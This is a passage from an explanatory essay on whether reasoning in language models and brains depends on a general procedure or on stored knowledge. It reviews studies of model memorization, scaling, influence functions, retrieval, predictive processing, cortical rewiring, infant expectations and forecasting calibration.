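A language model that can solve new puzzles can usually also name the capital of Mongolia. The general-procedure and stored-knowledge views differ on whether the model could lose thousands of such facts and still reason about as well as before.

### Two bits of fact per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented people to measure how many facts a model can hold. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, then described them in ordinary English sentences. Because these details were random, a model couldn't infer them from anything else and had to store them.

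A university picked from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits of information. A trained model that gives the right university a probability of one half is one bit short of certainty, so it has stored about 7.2 bits. Each person's details add up to 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much each model had stored in total and divided that by its number of parameters (adjustable weights), which ranged from 1 million to 500 million. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After further training, the models could also answer questions about these people, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

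A model stored 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit with 100 appearances. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

### 3.6 bits of raw memorization

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used meaningless strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens, the units of text a model reads, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, 64 more bits are enough to reconstruct the string, so the model has stored the other 640.

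The researchers trained small models on larger and larger sets of strings until the number of stored bits leveled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

The two figures differ partly because the experiments counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored slightly fewer facts because they used some of their capacity to memorize the wording. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of the data, and their strings had no grammar to learn. The figure also depends on training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the second method to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so no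 single constant holds for all networks.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a model with 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 14 gigabytes.

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.88 gigabytes) |
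| Random strings | 3.6 | 25.2 billion bits (3.15 gigabytes) |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 5.6 billion bits (0.7 gigabytes) |

Fourteen billion bits would hold the details of about 290 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. The totals for 7 billion parameters are extrapolated from smaller models. The largest model tested was 14 times smaller in the biography experiments and about 350 times smaller in the random-string experiments.

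### Why capacity is not need

These figures measure how much a model can store when researchers fill it with data that have no pattern. They don't show how much an ordinary model has stored, because most facts appear rarely in ordinary text and are mixed with a lot of junk. They also can't show how much of the stored information a model needs to reason.

Morris and colleagues found that storage limits can even encourage general learning. On real text, small training sets let models memorize individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about each passage and predicted new text better. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common.

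Modern models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It can still reproduce famous passages, but it cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text.

### Many skills learned in order of frequency

As language models get larger, their average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this curve is the sum of many sudden improvements. On this account, a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

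Suppose the kth most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned the first n, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the others, which gives

remaining error ∝ Σ k^−(α+1) over k > n, or approximately n^−α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model learns, n, grows in proportion to the model's size, and the error falls smoothly. For the Pythia family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta removes less than 6% of the remaining error, because the quanta still to be learned are rarely needed.

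Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work by training networks on 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. Each network learned most tasks suddenly, but its average error fell smoothly. The evidence from language was weaker. They grouped 10,000 of a small Pythia model's predictions by the weights each one depended on, and the predictions in many groups shared a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicted, but with a large margin of error. They also noted that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, which could mean that each depends on several quanta or that learning is gradual.

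Later work supports the idea that learning happens in sudden steps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual tokens in over 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. The error on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short period, then leveled off. Adding up these drops closely reproduced the smooth curve. Choosing training text according to when its tokens become learnable made the average error fall 11% faster.

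It is less certain that skill frequencies determine the shape of the curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks around a network of about 8,000 points. No small group of points or links dominated the data, but the error still fell along the same kind of curve. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the steepness of the curve comes from general features of transformers, and that skill frequencies mostly affect its height. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. Researchers still use the theory, as in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which relies on it to explain why a more expressive network design should learn more efficiently.

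The original version also treats skills as independent, which Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, try to correct. In their version, a network gives each skill a priority of

p / κ,

where p is how often the skill is needed and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Calculating x⁸, for instance, is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. In an experiment with small logical tasks, networks usually learned simple tasks before the harder ones that built on them. When the harder tasks were five times as common as the simple ones, most networks learned the harder ones first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So the mixture of training data can determine whether a network builds on reusable parts.

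Some of the skills in a long list may be very general, so the list may not support only the stored-knowledge view. Minniti and colleagues suggest that widely reused routines, such as identifying a noun phrase, support a much larger number of specialized ones, such as fixing a particular kind of programming error. A large model would then resemble the earlier example of a thousand domains sharing one procedure, which fits both views.

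### Tracing answers back to documents

If facts and reasoning depend on different parts of what a model has learned, they may also come from different training documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had affected each answer.

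Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too long, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error on the document. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The formula calculates how training on the document would shift the weights, given the rest of the data, and how that shift would change the answer's log-probability.

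The researchers looked for answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, other documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps but had little influence.

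The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For every slope question put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included one that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even though the numbers differed. This was not true of most factual questions.

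This is good evidence that the models had learned methods and were not just retrieving solutions. But documents that influenced one kind of reasoning generally did not influence another, so the methods look more like the many separate tools Hanson described than a single procedure for all subjects. The study also covered only simple mathematics and a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could have supplied the answers, though they think this unlikely.

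### Cutting out memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized material directly from a model's weights. They split the weights of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into components and estimated how sharply the model's average error would rise if each one changed. The average rises sharply if the component helps with many kinds of text, but hardly at all if it helps recite a single passage, because then the error rises a lot only on that passage.

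The researchers removed the components with the least average effect from three of the model's 32 layers. The model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on other tests.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
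| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

The edit therefore did much less damage to reasoning than to recitation, as we would expect on the general-procedure view. But arithmetic, which is a general method, suffered more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized many sums or does arithmetic with precise machinery that it uses for little else.

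The edit also damaged some facts much more than others. The model's accuracy at naming the heads of companies, a relation that is rare in its training text, fell by 78%, while its accuracy at naming each country's largest city hardly changed. This suggests the edit separated components that many tasks use from components that few tasks use, rather than reasoning from knowledge. The model kept most of its common knowledge, so its success at logic doesn't show that it could reason without knowledge.

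*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn few facts. One with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9% of the questions in a test of factual recall, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary model of the same design. When given a text to answer from, the models trained on anonymized text were better than ordinary models at judging whether their answers were right. But anonymized text contains plenty of information about how the world works, such as what rivers do and why people visit doctors.

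### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks developers should separate knowledge from reasoning. In June 2025, he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). It would run on a personal computer and look up facts as needed. According to Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026*, he has since estimated that a billion parameters could be enough.

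Karpathy does not expect developers to separate reasoning from knowledge by training small models on ordinary text. In an earlier post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Predicting the next word of a legal argument, for instance, takes both logic and law. He expected models to grow first, then help rewrite the data into a form from which smaller models could learn to think. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a small model can also learn from the probabilities a large model gives to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the correct token alone.

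### Small models with search

Results from 2026 support part of Karpathy's idea by showing that lookup can replace a great deal of storage for some factual questions. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model with a search tool easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. *ListQA* (2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists, and the best scored below 37% from memory. Supplying the right source text added 34 to 65 points, while extra reasoning helped little if a model lacked the facts.

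Some small models are poor at using retrieved text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. In a pilot with 200 questions, all four did worse with retrieved passages than without. One model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 14.5% to 6% or less, depending on the search method. The largest model fell only from 16.5% to 14%. The scoring required exact answers, which penalized wordy ones, but more lenient scoring did not change the overall conclusions.

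Factors other than size also matter. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two models of similar size on French trivia questions, with access to a search engine.

| Model | From memory | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% | 32 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% | 12 points |

The Llama model knew slightly more but gained much less. The researchers suggest that Qwen wrote better search queries, perhaps because it is newer and its developers trained it to use tools, but the two models differ in too many ways for one comparison to identify the cause. If the researchers are right, using a search engine is partly a general skill that training can improve without adding many facts. *Search From the Start* (2026) goes further by teaching small models to search during their main training instead of afterwards.

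Tests that allow search can also exaggerate how much a large model relies on it, because the model may already have stored many of the answers. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 37% of the test questions exactly right without search, compared with 19% for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Knowing what to look for

A model can usually see from a trivia question what to look up, but many real problems don't make this clear. Suppose a gardener's tomatoes have dark, sunken patches on the bottom. A search for "fungus on tomatoes" will produce advice about the wrong problem, because the usual cause is a lack of calcium in the fruit, often due to uneven watering. The gardener could instead search for a description of the patches, find the name "blossom end rot" and search for that. One search can therefore supply some of the knowledge needed for the next, but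 only if the searcher recognizes a useful result and doubts a misleading one.

Looking up missing knowledge is harder when nothing prompts a search. An engineer who has never heard of metal fatigue may see no reason to check whether an undamaged part will crack after a million small loads. The three language models that failed to recognize unlabeled values of gravitational force had a similar problem, and access to a physics textbook would not have prompted them to consult it.

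These failures add up over a long task. Suppose a task depends on 20 facts that a model has not stored, and the model has a 95% chance of noticing that it needs each one. If these chances are independent, it will notice all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the chance for each fact is 99%, it will notice all 20 about 82% of the time. A gap in background knowledge that hardly affects a trivia score could therefore ruin a long piece of work.

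*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a compromise in which the model stores broad knowledge, partly so that it can write good queries, and searches for rare or recent facts. This broad knowledge takes up much less space than the facts it helps the model find. For example, storing the fact that some medicines interact dangerously takes far less space than listing every pair. But that knowledge is still specific to medicine, and it helps little with other subjects, such as tomatoes.

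Reasoning can help language models recall facts they have stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, give the example of recalling Australia's capital by thinking through its major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. Telling models to think step by step improved their recall, and training them to reason about trivia questions raised their scores by 9.9% on the test used for training and by smaller amounts on four others. This kind of reasoning also requires stored knowledge, in this example that some capitals are purpose-built.

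## Predictive processing: one procedure in the brain, or many learned models?

Facts and reasoning are hard to separate in a language model because both come from the same training, and the brain presents a similar problem. According to theories called *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and corrects itself when it is wrong. Many supporters think that one correcting procedure runs throughout the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If they are right, the brain has a general procedure for world modeling, but it might explain only a little of what a person can predict.

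### Perception as inference

In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing involves *unconscious inference*. A large distant object can cast the same image on the retina as a small near one, so the image alone doesn't determine what is there. The visual system has to add assumptions that the viewer is unaware of. For example, people tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. Craik's small-scale model of reality belongs to the same tradition.

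In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned this idea into a working model of the visual cortex, a network with several levels. It repeats four steps:

1. A higher level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below.
2. The lower level subtracts the prediction from its actual activity. The remainder is the *prediction error*.
3. The lower level sends the error up.
4. The higher level adjusts its estimate of what is out there to reduce the error, then sends down a new prediction.

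Over a longer period, the same errors also change the connections between neurons, so that later predictions start out more accurate. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) shows that simple computing elements could do all this. The connections could learn by a Hebbian rule, which changes each one according to the activity of the two neurons it joins.

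Rao and Ballard trained their network on several thousand patches of five natural images. Its lowest level learned to respond to edges and bars at particular angles, as many neurons in the visual cortex do. The network also suggested why some real neurons fire strongly at a short bar but much less at a longer one. In natural images, a short piece of line is usually part of a longer one, so the network predicts long bars well and short bars badly. Neurons that carry prediction errors should therefore respond mainly to short bars. In the network, 28 of 32 error neurons behaved this way, but only five did after the researchers removed the predictions from the higher level.

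This shows the mechanism can work, but it is weaker evidence that the brain uses it. Rao and Ballard noted that connections within a single level could produce some of the same effects.

### One correction with numbers

Some errors are more reliable than others, so Rao and Ballard's network multiplies each error by what is now called its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the signal. An unreliable signal has a high variance and so a low precision.

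Suppose a person reaches for a cup in a dim kitchen. The person expects it to be 50 cm away, with a variance of 4 (a typical error of 2 cm). The eyes put it at 60 cm, with a variance of 16 (a typical error of 4 cm). If μ is the current estimate, it differs from what the eyes report by 60 − μ and from what the person expected by μ − 50. *Hybrid predictive coding* gives the quantity to minimize, which in this case is

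(60 − μ)² / (2 × 16) + (μ − 50)² / (2 × 4),

plus a constant. Each correction changes the estimate by

Δμ = η × [(60 − μ)/16 − (μ − 50)/4],

where η sets the size of the step. Let η be 1.6 and start at 50 cm. The eyes' error is 10 and the other is zero, so the estimate rises by 1.6 × 10/16, or 1 cm. At 51 cm, the eyes pull it outward by 9/16 and the expectation pulls it back by 1/4, so it rises by another 0.5 cm. The next step takes it to 51.75 cm, and it settles at 52 cm, where the two pulls are equal.

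Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the person turns on a light and the variance of the visual signal falls to 1, the same procedure settles at 58 cm, but only with a smaller η. If η stayed at 1.6, the estimate would jump back and forth between 50 and 66 cm.

### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston generalized this scheme using a quantity called *free energy*, which is complexity minus accuracy:

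F = KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − E[ln p(x|z)].

Here z is the hidden cause (the cup's distance), x is the sensory input, p(z) is what the person believed before looking, and q(z) is what the person believes now. The first term, complexity, measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones. The second term, accuracy, is the log probability of the input given its cause, averaged over the new beliefs. Free energy is low when a person explains the input well without changing their beliefs much.

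The table compares three estimates of the cup's distance, each with a variance of 3.2, the value that Bayes' rule gives.

| Estimate | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm (the expectation alone) | 0.01 | −5.53 | 5.54 |
| 52 cm (the compromise) | 0.51 | −4.41 | 4.92 |
| 60 cm (the eyes alone) | 12.51 | −2.41 | 14.92 |

Free energy can never be lower than the *surprise*, −ln p(x), which measures how improbable the input was. The surprise here is 4.92, so no estimate can do better than the compromise. *Flexible intentions* explains that an organism can minimize free energy using only the quantities available to it, which are its current beliefs and its model of how causes produce sensations. Free energy is also related to description length. Rao and Ballard pointed out that the quantity their network minimizes can represent the length of a code for its errors and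 parameters, much like a two-part code.

Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that any living thing that survives must behave as if it were minimizing free energy. It can do this by revising its beliefs or by acting so that its sensations match its predictions. For example, an animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can move into the sun.

Critics ask why animals don't sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing would surprise them. The usual answer is that animals don't expect to live in one, and that starving there would be very surprising. But this answer depends on what the animal already expects, which the principle doesn't specify. *Perception and self-organized instability* explains that researchers have to apply the principle to a particular model of how sensory inputs arise.

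### A shared procedure and unequal skill

Even if the whole cortex uses the same updating procedure, that procedure alone may not explain what people can predict. Suppose a second person in the dim kitchen applies the same rule to the same visual signal but expects the cup to be 30 cm away, and so estimates 36 cm. If the cup is really 53 cm away, the first person is wrong by 1 cm and the second by 17 cm, only because they expected different distances. Similarly, a chess master and a beginner could have the same cortical procedure and differ only in the expectations it starts from.

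A defender could reply that the procedure also produced the expectations, because prediction errors gradually change the brain's connections. That may be true of all learned expectations, but learning them takes experience, and the procedure didn't produce inherited ones. So the cortex could use a single procedure even if nearly all skill at prediction lies in learned or inherited expectations.

In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy develops predictive processing into a general account of the mind, arguing that minimizing prediction error is all the brain ever does. On his account, the brain has access only to the effects things have on the senses and has to infer their causes, so a person's grasp of the world depends on the quality of an internal model.

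Andy Clark accepts much the same mechanism but gives more weight to the body and its surroundings. A baseball player can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that its image seems to rise at a steady speed. If many skills work this way, people need less detailed models than Hohwy's account suggests. But this method is specific to catching balls and would not help with a different task, such as predicting the weather.

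### One circuit, repeated

The idea that the cortex uses one procedure is older than predictive processing. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, a narrow column of neurons running through its layers. On this proposal, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because it receives signals from the eyes, and the auditory cortex would handle vision if it received those signals instead.

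Most of the cortex has six layers with similar types of cell. In the standard theory of predictive processing, neurons in layers 2 and 3 send errors up to higher areas, while neurons in layers 5 and 6 send predictions down. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* reports that circuits kept alive outside an animal learned the timing of patterns. This suggests that the ability to learn some predictions is built into local circuits, though anticipating a pattern's timing is a simple skill.

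### Ferrets with rewired brains

The most famous evidence for a common procedure comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In day-old ferrets, the researchers surgically cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibers from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

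*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex of adult ferrets responded to lines at particular angles and were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets showed no such response to visual patterns.

The rewired cortex only partly resembled normal visual cortex, however. In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer different angles are arranged around points like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had about 1.1 of these pinwheels per square millimeter, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections had a pattern between those of normal auditory and visual cortex.

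Another experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when they showed a light to the normal side and right when they played a sound, then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound.

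*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the ferrets' ability to detect these lights, while damaging the ordinary visual pathway had little effect, so the ferrets were using the auditory cortex to detect them. The ferrets could also distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones, though they saw less detail than through the normal pathway.

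These tasks required little of the animals. Makin and Krakauer point out that detecting a light doesn't require sensitivity to the angles of lines, the most striking feature of the rewired cortex. The experiments didn't show that the ferrets could recognize a shape or anticipate where a moving object would go. Visual inputs also impaired the auditory cortex's tuning to sound, according to a 2012 paper by Mao and Pallas.

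Sur's team suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer accept this but say it makes the result less surprising, because the researchers had swapped two areas that were already alike. Nobody knows whether the same operation would work in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and is organized differently. The experiments are good evidence that vision and hearing share an early stage of processing, but they don't show whether reasoning uses the same procedure.

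### Limits on what the cortex can learn

Makin and Krakauer report that most newborns who lose part of the cortex to a stroke have lifelong disabilities. If any part of the cortex could learn any task, these children should recover by using another part. Language is a partial exception. Some children develop it normally after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates language, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which already play some part in language in most people.

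People blind from birth seem to offer a better case for flexibility, because their visual cortex is active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the visual cortex doubled their reading errors. However, these pulses affected reading more than pulses to the area that handles touch in the reading hand did, which would be odd if the visual cortex had merely taken on some of that area's work. Later experiments found that pulses to the visual cortex also disrupted how they processed word meanings. Most of the unusual activity is in higher visual areas, which may respond to several senses even in sighted people.

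Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex is never a blank slate, even in infancy. Its areas differ in gene activity, cells and connections. The fourth layer, for instance, is thick in the primary visual cortex but barely present in the motor cortex. These differences are compatible with a procedure that varies from area to area, but they make it harder to assume that findings from the visual cortex apply throughout the cortex.

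Brain damage can also remove one ability and spare most others. One patient, L.M., lost the ability to see motion but could still recognize objects and colors. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, so she couldn't tell when to stop. Like the inability to recognize faces, her case shows that the adult brain is specialized, but that specialization might have come from a general procedure learning from experience.

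Deficits present from birth are harder to explain this way. People with congenital amusia have trouble recognizing familiar tunes or noticing wrong notes, though their hearing and intelligence are otherwise normal. A weak general procedure should have affected other domains too. But a working general procedure could fail at music if it received poor information about pitch, so these cases don't rule one out.

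### What infants expect

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people are born with several systems of *core knowledge*, each limited to a domain such as objects, number, space or other people's actions. Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at an event, assuming that they look longer when something surprises them.

In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped against it. They apparently expected the box to still exist and to block the screen. In 1992 Karen Wynn hid a doll behind a screen and then added a second. Five-month-olds looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one doll.

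Critics reply that infants may look longer at a movement because it is more interesting, and that five months is enough time to learn a lot about objects. Experiments on chicks avoid the problem of earlier experience because researchers can control everything the birds see after hatching. Inexperienced chicks look for a missing object behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than behind one that is too small.

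In 1992 Spelke and colleagues reported that infants of about four months expected a hidden ball not to pass through a solid surface, but did not expect an unsupported ball to keep falling. An adult who understood physics would expect both. The infants seem to have had separate expectations about solidity and support, as the stored-knowledge view would suggest.

Core knowledge is compatible with predictive processing, because it can enter the equations as p(z), the beliefs held before seeing the evidence. But inherited expectations weaken the claim that a common procedure explains what people can predict, because some of their knowledge would have come from evolution instead of that procedure.

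### A framework that fits almost anything

The flexibility that lets predictive processing absorb core knowledge has also brought complaints that it can absorb any result. In the example of the cup, the final estimate is

μ = 50 + 10 × v₁/(v₁ + v₂),

where v₁ is the variance of the expectation and v₂ that of the visual signal. If a person says 57 cm, a theorist can set v₁ to 7 and v₂ to 3. Any other answer between 50 and 60 cm is just as easy to fit. Brain activity leaves similar freedom. A theorist can attribute a strong response to a large error, a weak response to low precision, and a strong response to an expected event to attention, which is supposed to raise precision.

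Defenders usually answer by separating the free-energy principle from theories about how the brain works. Friston compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics, a mathematical statement that no experiment could refute by itself. On this account, scientists should test particular theories, such as Rao and Ballard's claim that neurons send errors upward. They can also measure the variances separately, which limits their freedom to choose them. For example, they can test how well a person judges distance in dim light without any expectation of what it will be.

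This is a reasonable defense of the principle, but it means the principle can't be evidence that the cortex uses a common procedure. That evidence has to come from tests of the particular theories. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) uses several language models to score how well published findings support the framework's hypotheses.

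### Recent tests in the cortex

For decades, researchers looked for prediction errors by playing a sound repeatedly and then changing it. The brain responds more strongly to the new sound, but this doesn't require a prediction. Neurons adapt to repeated stimulation by responding less, and a new sound reaches neurons that have not adapted.

A better test uses sequences. An animal hears AAAB many times and then hears AAAA. The last A, called a *global oddball*, is a surprise even though it repeats the sound before it, so adaptation should not increase the response. Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025), in *Predictive coding*, reviewed experiments of this kind. Brain scans and scalp recordings often showed responses to global oddballs in sensory areas, as the theory predicts. But when researchers recorded the firing of neurons in monkeys, they found no such responses in early and middle sensory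 areas. They found them in the prefrontal cortex, but only in about 2% of neurons in one study and 9% in another.

Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the theory with visual sequences in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*. The later version, *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2025), reports results from mice and monkeys. Only neurons in higher areas responded to global oddballs, and the signals seemed to travel down from there, whereas the theory says that errors travel up. More than half of the neurons responded most to a change that the animals had learned to expect. The researchers also found no sign that the brain subtracts its predictions from its input.

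Other experiments fit the theory better. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports that some neurons respond when an expected sound fails to arrive. Adaptation does not easily explain this, because there is no new sound. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* found that predictability had larger effects in the upper layers of the cortex, where the standard theory places its error neurons.

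*Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*, from January 2026, reports that neurons in the primary visual cortex responded more to an unexpected image, and that this stronger response depended on signals from a higher brain area. But the neurons did not respond less to a predictable image than to the same image in a neutral context. Signals from higher areas may therefore amplify responses to unexpected images without suppressing responses to expected ones.

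Gabhart and colleagues propose a replacement theory called predictive routing, in which slow rhythms prepare parts of the cortex to suppress expected inputs. In this theory, an unexpected input produces a strong response because it reaches cortex that isn't prepared to suppress it, so the brain doesn't need special error neurons. In recordings from 14 mice, surprising images strengthened faster rhythms in early visual areas, as the theory predicts. If the theory is right, the cortex may still have a common procedure, but not the one Rao and Ballard described.

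Results from people are no more consistent. *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials* found little evidence that cues about the next stimulus changed scalp recordings. Schlossmacher, Schlotmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for early and late prediction error-associated ERP responses during probabilistic cueing*, found stronger early and late responses to infrequent images. Solyga and Keller (2026), in *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, found larger responses to mismatches between people's movements and what they saw than to ordinary oddball stimuli. Passive viewing may therefore be a poor test, because predicting the results of its own movements matters more to an animal than predicting a series of sounds.

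Some brain signals that look like predictions may have another explanation. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Predicting the future or remembering the past?*, the neuroscientist Farzaneh Najafi discusses signals in the visual and parietal cortex of mice that carry information about the time since the last stimulus rather than a prediction of the next. *Behavioral engagement and stimulus regularities coordinate auditory-prefrontal network activity* (Yu, 2026) reports responses in macaques that fit predictive processing but could be partly due to repetition, novelty or how much a sound stands out.

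In Rao and Ballard's model, prediction errors at the lowest level concern simple features such as edges. *Feature-specific predictive processing* (Richter, Uran and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that prediction errors in early sensory areas, if they occur, may instead reflect surprise at a higher level, such as at an unexpected kind of object. In that case, even the simplest visual areas would depend on what a person has learned about objects.

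## Whether skill at prediction transfers between unrelated subjects

Researchers can measure how widely people's skill at prediction extends by asking the same people to predict events in several subjects. In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), the writer Scott Alexander asked whether people who are right about one controversial question, such as the effects of a higher minimum wage, also tend to be right about others, such as the correct interpretation of quantum mechanics.

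Suppose a group of people forecast both elections and disease outbreaks, and their accuracy in the two subjects has a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence may explain part of this. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in each subject, the correlation that remains among equally intelligent people is

(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2.

Researchers also need to adjust for effort and access to facts, since some people work harder or read more news than others. Whatever remains would be evidence of a skill at prediction that works across subjects. But a supporter of the general-procedure view could object that intelligence may be the general procedure, in which case adjusting for it removes what the researchers were looking for.

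Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a forecasting method to a random half of a group, then testing everyone in subjects that the lesson didn't cover. The two halves should start out about equal in intelligence, effort and knowledge, so a large difference in their accuracy probably comes from the lesson.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters have good *calibration* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose three people forecast rain for ten days. It rains on four of the first five days and one of the last five.

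| Forecaster | Chance of rain, first five days | Chance of rain, last five days | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
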